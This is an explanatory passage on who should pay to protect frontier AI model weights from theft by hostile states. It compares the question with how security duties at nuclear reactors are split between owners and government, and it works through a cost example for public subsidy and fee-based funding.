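Taxpayers normally pay to protect companies from foreign armies and spies. Gekker and colleagues argue that no AI company can handle hostile states alone, and they recommend public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first among the priorities they considered. Deterrence can require powers that developers lack, such as threatening a foreign government with sanctions. Gekker and some co-authors work for companies that sell AI security, so they may benefit if governments follow this advice.

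In the United States, the owner of a nuclear reactor has to defend it against a specified threat, such as a well-armed group with help from an insider. Federal rules don't require the owner to defend it against attack by an enemy of the United States, which is the government's job. If responsibility for protecting weights were divided in a similar way, developers might pay for protection against criminals and insiders, while the government helped to pay for protection against the most capable states. But the line would be harder to draw for weights, because an attack on a reactor is obvious, while a spy agency can steal weights quietly and make the theft look like the work of criminals.

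The main objection to public funding is that the developer chose to create something that states want to steal. A company that profits from a dangerous product should arguably pay to keep it safe, as a chemical company pays for its own fences. If taxpayers cover the cost, the developer has less reason to ask whether it needs to build the model or keep copies in so many places.

Against a state that doesn't compete for customers, the $3 billion programme described earlier would save society $15 billion on average but save the developer only $300 million. The developer would therefore need at least $2.7 billion in public money to adopt it voluntarily. A government could instead require the programme, but then the developer would bear the full cost, and a small one might go out of business or stop building frontier models.

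The government could also combine the two policies by paying for the programme at first and recovering the money through yearly fees from all frontier developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.
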